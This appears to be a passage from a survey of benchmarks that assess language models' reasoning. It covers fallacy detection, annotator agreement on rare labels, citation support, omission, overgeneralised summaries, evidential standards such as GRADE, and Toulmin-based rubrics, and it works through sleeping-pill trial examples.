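GPT-3.5, the best model in the original MAFALDA study, had an F1 of 0.63 for finding fallacious passages and 0.14 when it also had to name the exact type. Four people who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19. The scoring is strict, giving only partial credit for marking too many or too few sentences, but the human score of 0.19 also shows that careful readers can be far from an agreed answer.

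Newer models do much better on LOGIC. Papadopulos and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. Given only a list of fallacy names, the models chose the right one for 56% to 63% of the examples. The researchers then added typical patterns that o4-mini had extracted from the training examples, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." This raised accuracy to between 64% and 73%, and adding similar worked examples brought o4-mini to 74%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

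Many of the remaining errors are defensible. In one LOGIC example, a doctor sees no reason to stop using a drug because it has been standard practice in the department for years, with good results. The dataset's label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice was appeal to popularity, which seems at least as good. When o4-mini listed five possible patterns for each example, the right type came first 67% of the time and appeared on the list 88.5% of the time. *ArgBench* (2026) reports a similar case in which Llama-3.3-70B labeled an appeal to emotion a false dilemma because the argument offered two extreme options.

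Scores on other datasets need to be compared with a baseline. On US election debates, o4-mini scored 67.3% when given only the names of the fallacies, but always answering "emotional language" would score nearly as well, because 62.5% of the test examples are in that category. Showing the model similar examples from the training data raised its score to 81.7%, a more meaningful gain.

These tests of naming fallacies all leave out the harder question of whether a text contains one at all. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) examines a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, which has eight fallacy types and a "none" label. When the classifier got a fallacious comment wrong, it answered "none" 76.9% of the time (margin of error 65% to 87%) and chose the wrong type the rest of the time. It was better at telling the types apart than at noticing fallacies. This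 fits the bridge example, since a text shows an argument's form but may not include the fact that makes it faulty.

Models told to look for fallacies tend to make the opposite mistake. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding et al., 2025) mixed 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke questions, such as why meteors always land in craters, with 502 ordinary sentences from the web. All nine models tested caught nearly every fallacy but also flagged many of the ordinary sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, criticized the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. Models that reason at length before answering raised more false alarms than the others, although they were generally better at naming the type of fallacy.

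Half the sentences in that test are fallacious, which inflates the score of a detector that flags too much. A program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.67, but this would fall below 0.10 if only 5% of the sentences were fallacious.

### Emotional wording and human readers

Anything that makes people overlook fallacies also distorts the scores of detectors tested against human labels. Chen and colleagues tested whether emotional wording makes people overlook them. They took 200 arguments from the five most common fallacy types in LOGIC and had language models write four emotional versions of each, using loaded words, a vivid image or a personal story. One of the original arguments is that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. One emotional version adds a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room.

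Three people labelled each of the 1,000 arguments as one of the five fallacy types or as "none". Their F1 was 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments they considered fallacious fell less, from about 91% to 86%. So people still usually noticed that an argument was fallacious but were worse at identifying the type. They found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

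The readers also reported what they felt. F1 was 0.28 when they felt fear, 0.34 when they felt sadness, 0.44 when they felt no emotion, and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. This does not establish that fear makes people miss fallacies, because the researchers did not control who felt what, and the arguments that frightened people may have been harder.

The main result also has weaknesses. Agreement between annotators was uneven, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.59. In an earlier check, the rewriting had preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. That check included a rewriting style that Chen and colleagues later excluded because it often changed the reasoning, so the final set is probably better, but some of the drop may still come from arguments whose fallacy had changed. Because every original argument was fallacious, the experiment cannot distinguish worse detection from a general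 reluctance to criticise emotional writing. Either would give an emotional writer a lower fallacy count than a dry writer who made the same mistakes.

### Fallacies that models produce

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tests whether models will write fallacies on request, whereas the studies so far test whether people and programs recognise them. Its 80 claims are split evenly between true claims, widely accepted opinions, contested claims and false claims. It asked four models to deflect from each claim by attacking its author, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing (whataboutism) or changing the subject (a red herring). Fifteen versions of the request, with five attempts at each, produced 23,990 usable responses.

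Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored the responses without seeing which model had written them or what the request was.

| Model | Responses with a fallacy | Outright refusals | Responses that name the fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.6% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 52.8% | 33.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 31.4% |

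For each model, the shares of fallacies and refusals add up to about 100%. The fallacy rate therefore mostly measures how often a model complies, and doesn't show how often it argues badly when asked an ordinary question. Claude also named the fallacy in nearly all of its fallacious responses, so they were closer to textbook examples than to attempts at deception.

The two judges agreed in 97.8% of cases on whether a response contained any fallacy, with a kappa of 0.94. That is much higher agreement than people reached in the studies above, but the task was easier because almost every response was either a refusal, which is easy to recognise, or a fallacy written to order. Kappa fell to 0.68 on the subtler question of whether a response contained a red herring. No human validated any of the labels. Kanke notes that two judges can agree and both be wrong, and treats the finer categories as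 provisional.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, measured fallacies that models commit without being asked to. They gave 38 models 383 logic puzzles and asked what, if anything, followed. The puzzles invite a mistake that people often make. Suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, because the king reminds them of the first possibility. But Mary may not have an ace, since Sally could also have a king if the second possibility is true.

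On average, the models answered 40.6% of the puzzles correctly, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models that people rate more highly in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of these fallacies, including half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

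These models are old, and the researchers kept only puzzles whose tempting answer is a fallacy, so 40.6% is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary questions. The puzzles also test formal deduction, so they don't measure how often a model attacks a person or appeals to the wrong expert in everyday answers. Measuring that would require a large sample of such answers with reliable labels.

### Counting something rare

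When fallacies are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as with the link checker. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages contain a fallacy. A detector with 80% sensitivity (the share of fallacious passages it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of sound passages it doesn't flag) would flag 40 fallacious passages and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags would be correct.

The detector's errors also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model's answers were fallacious twice as often, in 100 passages out of 1,000, the detector would flag 80 of those passages and 90 sound ones. That total of 170 is only 26% higher than the first model's count.

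In principle a benchmark can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05, which is correct. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result substantially. If the true specificity is 92%, the detector flags 116 passages, and a correction based on 90% gives an estimate that 2.3% are fallacious. If it is 88%, the detector flags 154 and the estimate is 7.7%. Measuring a specificity of about 90% to within two percentage points takes about 860 sound passages, and annotators would first have to agree that those passages are sound.

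Agreement is itself hard to measure when fallacies are rare. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 passages.

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 25 | 25 |
| Rater A does not | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 950 passages, or 95%. But each flags 5% of the passages, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and

kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

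The 95% agreement comes mostly from passages that neither rater flagged. When one rater flags a passage, the other agrees only half the time. Both would still report that 5% of the passages are fallacious, so matching totals do not show that two raters flagged the same passages.

DeflectBench is a real example of this. Its judges had to identify soft refusals, in which a model complies but adds disclaimers that undercut the result. About 5% of responses were soft refusals, and the judges agreed on 94.7% of all responses, with a kappa of 0.45. Kanke also reports a score of 0.94 on AC1, a statistic that rarity affects less. Kappa is more informative for a count, where it matters whether the judges find the same rare cases.

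Other ways of calculating agreement can hide the problem altogether. Blanco, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *SLURG*, a small student project on posts about the war in Ukraine, measured how much the passages marked by two annotators overlapped. If neither annotator used a label on a post, that counted as perfect agreement. Applied to the table above, this method would give 0.95 even though the raters share only 25 of the 75 passages that either of them flagged, or 33%. (This assumes that they mark the same words whenever both flag a passage.)

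### What a count would show

Even a perfect count of fallacies would not show which conclusions are false, because a bad reason for believing something is not a reason to disbelieve it. One of the circular arguments in LOGIC is that J.K. Rowling is a wonderful writer because she writes so well, and many people who reject that argument would accept its conclusion.

DeflectBench allows a rough test of whether a fallacious response indicates which side is right, because it includes both true and false claims. A model that responds to "The Earth is flat" by insulting the speaker has committed a fallacy while opposing a falsehood. The models refused 27.1% of requests about true claims and 25.5% of requests about false ones. Almost all other responses contained a fallacy, so the models attacked false claims with fallacies about as often as true ones. Knowing that a response was fallacious would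 not help a reader guess which side was right. Kanke ensured this by requesting deflections of both kinds of claim.

Outside such an experiment, a fallacy can be weak evidence against a conclusion, because a writer who had a good argument would usually have used that instead. Suppose a conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and writers use fallacies 20% of the time when defending true conclusions and 40% of the time when defending false ones. Seeing a fallacy then lowers the probability that the conclusion is true from 50% to 33%. The real percentages are unknown and surely differ between subjects.

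It is also unsafe to infer that a passage is well argued because no fallacy was found in it. The detector with 80% sensitivity leaves 865 passages unflagged, and only 10 of them contain a fallacy, mainly because most passages had none to begin with. But a list of true facts with no conclusion is also free of fallacies, and so is a refusal to answer. Training a model to lower its fallacy count might therefore make it argue less. Dividing the count by the number of arguments would help, although annotators would then have to agree on what counts as an argument.

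Some of the worst arguments also show no flaw in the text itself. A company that ran five drug trials and published only the two successes can write a careful report with a modest conclusion. A fallacy detector would find nothing wrong with the report unless it had information about the other three trials.

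## Can a benchmark tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion?

An evidential standard sets how much evidence, and what kind, a writer needs before stating a conclusion with a given strength. For example, it determines whether two successful trials are enough to call a drug effective. A benchmark can split that standard into four questions. Is relevant evidence missing? Does the cited source support the sentence? Is the source good enough? Is the wording stronger than the evidence justifies?

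### Forty patients and a general claim

Suppose a hospital tests a new sleeping pill on 40 adults with insomnia. For four weeks, 20 take the pill and 20 take a placebo. Sleep improves for 13 people on the pill and 5 on the placebo. Someone asks a model about the pill and gets the answer "This pill improves sleep", with a citation to the trial.

Whether evidence is missing depends on what other studies exist. If a later trial with 600 patients found no benefit, the answer omits the most important study of the pill. Checking the sentence against the page it cites would not reveal that omission.

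The cited trial only partly supports the sentence. It found that more people with insomnia slept better on the pill over four weeks, but it did not test people without insomnia or longer use. A judge would accept or reject the citation depending on how strict they are.

The trial is a much better source than a customer's testimonial because it had a placebo group, but it was small. The share of patients who improved was 40 percentage points higher with the pill, and with so few patients the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65 points.

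The wording "improves sleep" goes too far because it doesn't limit who benefits or for how long, and it expresses no uncertainty. "In one small trial, more people with insomnia slept better on the pill than on a placebo" would match the evidence from that trial but still leave out the trial with 600 patients. An answer can therefore pass the question about wording and fail the one about missing evidence.

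### Measuring what an answer leaves out

The recall measures described earlier compare an answer with a target number of facts or a reference list. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds the reference list automatically and gives more weight to important facts.

Their program first retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for some other topics. A language model extracts short facts from the documents, and the program merges near-duplicates. Another prompt asks a model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how important it is among all the facts listed). The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

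importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

The weights α and β are both 1 in the main version. The program ranks the facts by importance and can drop the least important ones. Finally, a model judges whether the answer covers each fact. An answer covers a fact if a careful reader who had only the answer would be confident that the fact is true.

weighted recall = importance of the covered facts ÷ importance of all the facts

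A list for the sleeping pill might look like this.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients slept better in a trial of 40 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A trial of 600 patients found no benefit | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The pill can cause drowsiness the next day | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| The company launched the pill in 2019 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that omits only the launch date and one that omits only the larger trial both have an unweighted recall of 75%. Their weighted recall is 95% and 68%, respectively. But an answer that omits only the drowsiness gets a weighted recall of 73%, only slightly higher than the answer without the larger trial, even though that trial could reverse the conclusion. The model that rates the facts is given the question but not the answer, so its ratings cannot reflect how much a fact matters to the answer's conclusion.

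Jafari and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for two of their three sets of prompts. On LongForm, a mixed set of writing tasks, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a plain recall of 7.2%. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including GPT-4o-mini, with a recall of 42.6% and a precision of 38.6%. The models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

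No model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1%, whereas the original FActScore study found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Most of the failed claims went beyond the retrieved documents rather than contradicting them, so the low scores may be due as much to the retrieval as to the models. Jafari and colleagues also report no human check of the importance ratings.

### Who decides what a complete answer contains?

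Any measure of omission needs a list of what the answer should have included. If the list comes from a search, it will lack whatever the search missed. If the program had found only the trial of 40 patients, an answer that described only that trial would have had perfect recall. The extraction prompt could cause further gaps, because its instructions are to list new or unusual facts and avoid general statements, so "Most trials of this pill found no effect" might be left out.

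Experts can write the list instead. For HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each question, with points for each criterion. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even under accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% were for false statements.

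The physicians had chatbot answers in mind, though, which tend to be somewhat longer than an overview's average of 283 words. Someone who types a question into a search box may not want every caveat a doctor would give, so part of the low completeness score reflects a choice about what the overview is for. Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. Their agreement with one another was 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would get about 0.5. GPT-4.1, which did the grading, agreed with them slightly more, at 0.707.

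The problem is easier when a full account already exists. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,000 news previews, each a headline with a picture, and treated the full article as the complete account. One preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article is largely about public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. A language model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the whole article, then judged whether the difference was large enough to mislead. Li and colleagues kept only the previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict. Three people checked the 1,000 test items and agreed with at least 94% of the labels, but dropping the disputed previews had already made the task easier.

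Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42% of the previews that misled by omission and correctly passed 95% of the others. A version of it that reasons at length before answering caught 71% but passed only 68%. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B caught 76% and passed 96%. After training on the benchmark's examples, the 8B model caught 88% and passed 84%.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, similarly compares what readers will probably infer from a public statement with what the evidence warrants. One example is a post that gives correct figures for changes in American poverty under two presidents. Readers will probably conclude that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it, because the post leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief payments, much as the speed-camera passage left out towns without cameras. Yi takes the warranted interpretation from professional fact-checkers, so here too somebody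 has already done the research. Given only the claim and a little context, five recent models could often predict what readers would infer. They were much worse at explaining how the statement misled, especially when it misled by omission.

Selected true fragments can lead human or machine readers to false beliefs, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*.

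### When the search itself is one-sided

Evidence can be selected one-sidedly without anyone intending it. A research agent (a language model that searches for documents and writes a report with citations) may find a supporting study early, search for similar ones, and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Every citation in its one-sided report can still be accurate.

To measure whether an agent's evidence is one-sided, *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the pool of available documents in advance and scores each document from −1 (fully against a claim) to +1 (fully for it). If five documents score +1 and five score −1, the pool averages 0. An agent that reads three supporting documents and one opposing document has an average of 0.5, so its evidence is one-sided even if its report describes all four faithfully.

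The researchers gave a public research agent 36 debatable claims and changed only the order of the search results. After the agent had read two documents, their average stance differed from the full pool's by 0.57. Whether supporting or opposing documents came first changed the average stance of what it read by 0.58. In 49% of cases, that average fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the pool's. The effect was smaller on 200 questions from medical reviews, where other agents read four studies and the order changed the average by 0.24.

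Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that predicts the score of every document in the pool. It then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent read, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to pick. The full correction cut the error on the debatable claims from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone cut it to 0.24, so the adjustment for selective reading added little on this test. The method also needs a log of the search that includes the probability of choosing each document, and a reader of the finished report does not have that log.

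The pool's average is also a crude standard, because every document counts equally. Of the two sleeping pill trials, the one with 40 patients would count as much as the one with 600. Xiao and colleagues call equal weighting a convention and note that their method would also work if documents were weighted by quality, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

### Does the cited source support the sentence?

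Citations are easier to check because the sentence and its source are both available. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents built on 14 models with 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with the pages it cited and tested whether the links worked. A language model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

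| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks whether a few links lead to sensible pages would greatly overestimate how well the citations support the text. Support also got worse with more searching. When GPT-5.4 could make only two searches or other tool calls, 79% of its citations supported their sentences, but with 150 calls only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

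Some of these failures may come from the scoring rules. If a paragraph has one citation at the end, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. The program also checks each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources, each supporting half of it, can fail both checks. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judging model's verdicts by hand to adjust it, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched people's.

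Other audits have produced very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the 2025 benchmark DeepResearch Bench put citation accuracy between 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) and 94% (Claude with search). Results also differ between two 2026 studies of Google's AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) extracted 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements about health. Of all statements, cited or not, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

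Differences in the questions explain part of that gap, since many trending searches are about sport or entertainment, while the health questions were often long and complicated. The studies also applied different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even in vaguer terms, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to that statement. Their classifier also accepted fewer statements than people did. It accepted 47.1%, and they raised the estimate to 56.7% after comparing its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements. Because that sample was small, the estimate has a wide margin, from 45% to 69%.

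How a scorer treats partial support can matter more than any of this. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations by three models to real biomedical papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The same citations would score 37% if partial support counted as failure and 84% if it counted as success. The sentence about the sleeping pill falls in the partly supported group.

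*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a separate label for partial support. Its judging model must preserve conditions, dates and denominators, and must not supply missing premises. It also judges separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Evidence found elsewhere can affect only the verdict on truth.

In the study of health overviews, how well the citations supported an overview had almost no correlation with its accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on the physicians' criteria and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write much of the answer from what it learned in training, or may look for citations afterwards. In either case, a high citation score would mean that the answer is easy to check,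 which is useful, but not that it is right.

### Is the source good enough?

Many measures of source quality rate the publisher. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores for 11,520 web domains, based on ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scored 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. For health, however, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. They checked whether each page named its authors and their credentials, gave references and dates, disclosed conflicts of interest, and presented itself as a supplement to seeing a doctor.

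Both results could be correct, because the questions, the comparison pages and the criteria all differed. But neither standard measures the quality of the evidence on the page. A domain score gives a newspaper's careful investigation and its horoscope the same rating. Under the health criteria, pages earn credit for good labelling. Pages that scored higher on one set of these criteria, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, came with very slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.05).

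Classifying sources by type has the same limit. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,942 citations that ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews gave in reply to mental health questions. In English, government bodies and commercial health sites each supplied 22.6% of the citations and academic sources 21.6%. For questions about medication, the commercial share rose to 33.7%, which matters because some commercial sites have a financial interest in the answer. But both trials of the sleeping pill would count as academic, so a reader could not use this label to see that the larger one deserves more trust.

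Benchmarks for research reports often use "source quality" to mean something else. *DREAM* (2026) defines it as the reliability of the evidence behind a report's claims, but lists factuality and citation integrity as its measures. A report that cited the small trial accurately could do well on both.

A report can also cite good sources only to make its conclusion look supported. *PseudoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents will write pseudoscience. It rates from 1 to 5 how far a report uses respected scientists, theories or institutions to lend surface support to its central claim, so a report that cites only reputable sources could still get the worst score.

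### Does the wording go further than the evidence?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether the summaries broadened results by dropping the limits on who or what a finding covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". They also checked for summaries that changed the past tense, which describes a particular sample, to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

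The table below gives the share of texts with at least one such generalisation for 100 medical abstracts. The second prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

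Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make a model more likely to produce them, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, reduced the problem in the models where they could change that setting. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

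Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds that a summary contained a generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which goes a little further than the evidence. If 20% of the expert summaries contained a generalisation, for example, about 55% of the model summaries would contain one, which is less than three times as many.

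The method catches some serious changes. One study found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and didn't mention the doses or the 26 weeks. But the method also flags harmless changes. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and kept the limit to adults with obesity, but the method still counted this as an overgeneralisation. It could also count a cautious sentence containing "may" as an overgeneralisation.

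The grammatical categories also do not distinguish a cause from an association. An abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the larger change is from association to cause. The women who made healthy choices may also have been richer or had better medical care, which could explain their lower risk.

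This study checks models against the original text, which may itself overstate its evidence. If the paper on the insomnia trial had included the sentence "This pill improves sleep", a model that repeated it would pass. Judging whether the trial supports that sentence would take someone who can assess the trial.

Numerical confidence is easier to check than words such as "may" and "probably". If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 conclusions, about 80 of them should be true. But the check requires knowing which ones are true, and for many questions about medicine or policy nobody will know for years. The check also averages over all the conclusions, so a model can pass even if its confidence is much too high on drugs and too low on history.

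### Whose standard should apply?

A benchmark that accepted only conclusions supported by a randomised trial might suit claims about sleeping pills, but it would reject nearly everything historians believe about ancient Rome. Historians ask who wrote a document, how soon after the event, and whether an independent source agrees. An English or American criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Someone choosing a restaurant can reasonably rely on one friend's opinion.

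Supporters of field-specific standards can point to GRADE, a system that many medical bodies use to write guidelines. It rates the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or involved different patients from those in question, or if other studies probably went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

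GRADE also links the certainty rating to the wording of the conclusion. Reviewers write that a drug "improves" sleep when certainty is high, "probably improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. If the trial of 40 patients were the only one, the evidence would start at high certainty and lose one or two levels for imprecision, so "probably" or "may" would be right. But GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together, usually after a systematic search. With the trial of 600 included, the conclusion would probably be that the pill makes little or no difference. GRADE therefore covers all four questions in one procedure, though it requires trained reviewers and much of it depends on their judgement.

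The study of health overviews also gives some support to specific standards. One of HealthBench's general criteria is that an answer contains no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. In other criteria, physicians named a particular false or harmful claim to watch for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% made such a claim.

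General instructions may fail for a similar reason when models analyse data. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked models for code to predict outcomes such as a child's risk of harm if a welfare agency does not step in. The agency's records include children it did help, so a program trained on all the records will underestimate the risk for children who would have benefited from help. Without a hint, only 23% of the newer models' child-welfare programs dealt with this problem, and only 2% of their healthcare programs dealt with a similar one. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% did. The models were writing analyses rather than judging them, but a judge could easily miss the same requirement unless its instructions mention it.

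The case for a general standard starts from the idea that a writer should never state a conclusion more strongly than the evidence makes it probable. On this view, the fields do not disagree about what evidence is. They demand different probabilities because mistakes cost different amounts. It makes sense to act on a conclusion when its probability is greater than

harm of acting if it is false ÷ (harm of acting if it is false + harm of not acting if it is true)

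If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If going to a bad restaurant and missing a good one are equally bad, a 50% chance that the restaurant is good is enough to go. A model that reported probabilities honestly could let the people who have to act set these thresholds, and one benchmark could then compare its answers about medicine with its answers about history. Using the same rule for every subject also makes it easier to notice when a model demands more evidence for conclusions it was trained to avoid.

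But working out the probability already takes specialist knowledge. The probability that the sleeping pill works, given one positive trial of 40 patients, depends on how often such results have held up in larger trials. A historian needs similar knowledge about forgeries to judge whether a charter is genuine. Courts also exclude some evidence for reasons unrelated to its reliability, such as how the police obtained it, so a court can rightly acquit a defendant who is very probably guilty.

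A benchmark could combine the two approaches by using one general rule for wording and letting specialists in each field say how strong each kind of evidence is. Some questions would still fall under two standards. A patient who asks whether the sleeping pill damaged her liver may get "unproven" from a medical reviewer and "more likely than not" from a civil court, based on the same records, and both answers can be right. Before scoring a model's reply, the benchmark would have to establish whether she was asking for the medical or the legal answer.

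## Can a rubric score a whole argument?

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking work, such as the one a teacher uses for essays. A rubric for arguments can cover evidence, inference, scope and objections, so a reader could catch an unanswered objection, a reason that doesn't support its claim and an overstated conclusion in one reading. But applying each criterion takes judgement, and the score means little unless different readers reach similar judgements.

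### Scoring the parts of an argument

Many rubrics start from Toulmin's model, which divides a practical argument into six parts, including the warrant. The table adapts an example from *GroundWork* (2026) about a city debating protected bike lanes.

| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The city should build protected bike lanes |
| Grounds | The evidence for it | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries |
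| Warrant | Why the evidence bears on the claim | The lanes prevent injuries, and would do so here too |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Injuries fell in other cities after they built such lanes |
| Qualifier | A limit on strength or scope | Especially on busy urban corridors |
| Rebuttal | When the claim may not hold | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access |

A critic can accept the injury figures and still attack the warrant. Perhaps the lanes are on streets that were already quiet.

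The model becomes a scoring scheme when someone rates how well each part of an argument does its job. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a GPT-4o judge to rate the logical quality of a recommendation from 1 to 5. The judge looks for grounds, warrants and backing in the reasoning, and checks whether the response deals with the main trade-offs and constraints. It is told not to reward or penalise the stance. A judge like this has to rate how good the parts are as well as check that they are present, because a bad argument can have most of them. For example, "The senator has three children, and parents of three are good at cutting queues, so her plan will probably cut hospital waiting times" has grounds, a warrant and a qualifier.

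Combining the ratings can also cause problems. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), three language models score medical reasoning from 1 to 5 on dimensions based on Toulmin's parts. If the highest and lowest scores differ by three or more, the program takes the middle score, and otherwise it takes the rounded mean. This guards against a stray score, but it can also raise the result when one model lowers its score. For example, scores of 3, 5 and 5 give a result of 4, but if the first model lowers its score to 2 because of a worse flaw, the result rises to 5.

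Warrants are the hardest part to score because writers often leave them out. *WarrantScore* (2026) cites a study in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants that GPT-4 supplied for arguments, compared with 45.5% of those that people wrote. So a model can reconstruct a missing warrant fairly well, which is useful for analysing an argument. But a judge that supplies the missing step itself may not notice that the writer omitted it.

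### Persuading without being cogent

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on a large body of argumentation theory to divide argument quality into three main dimensions. Later work such as *ArgBench* uses the same three.

An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. "Acceptable" means worthy of belief, because raters often cannot establish whether a premise is true. A cogent argument may therefore have a false premise, so a cogency score cannot replace a fact check. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience, which depends on the writer's credibility and the argument's emotional appeal, clarity, style and order. It is reasonable if it helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable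 objections.

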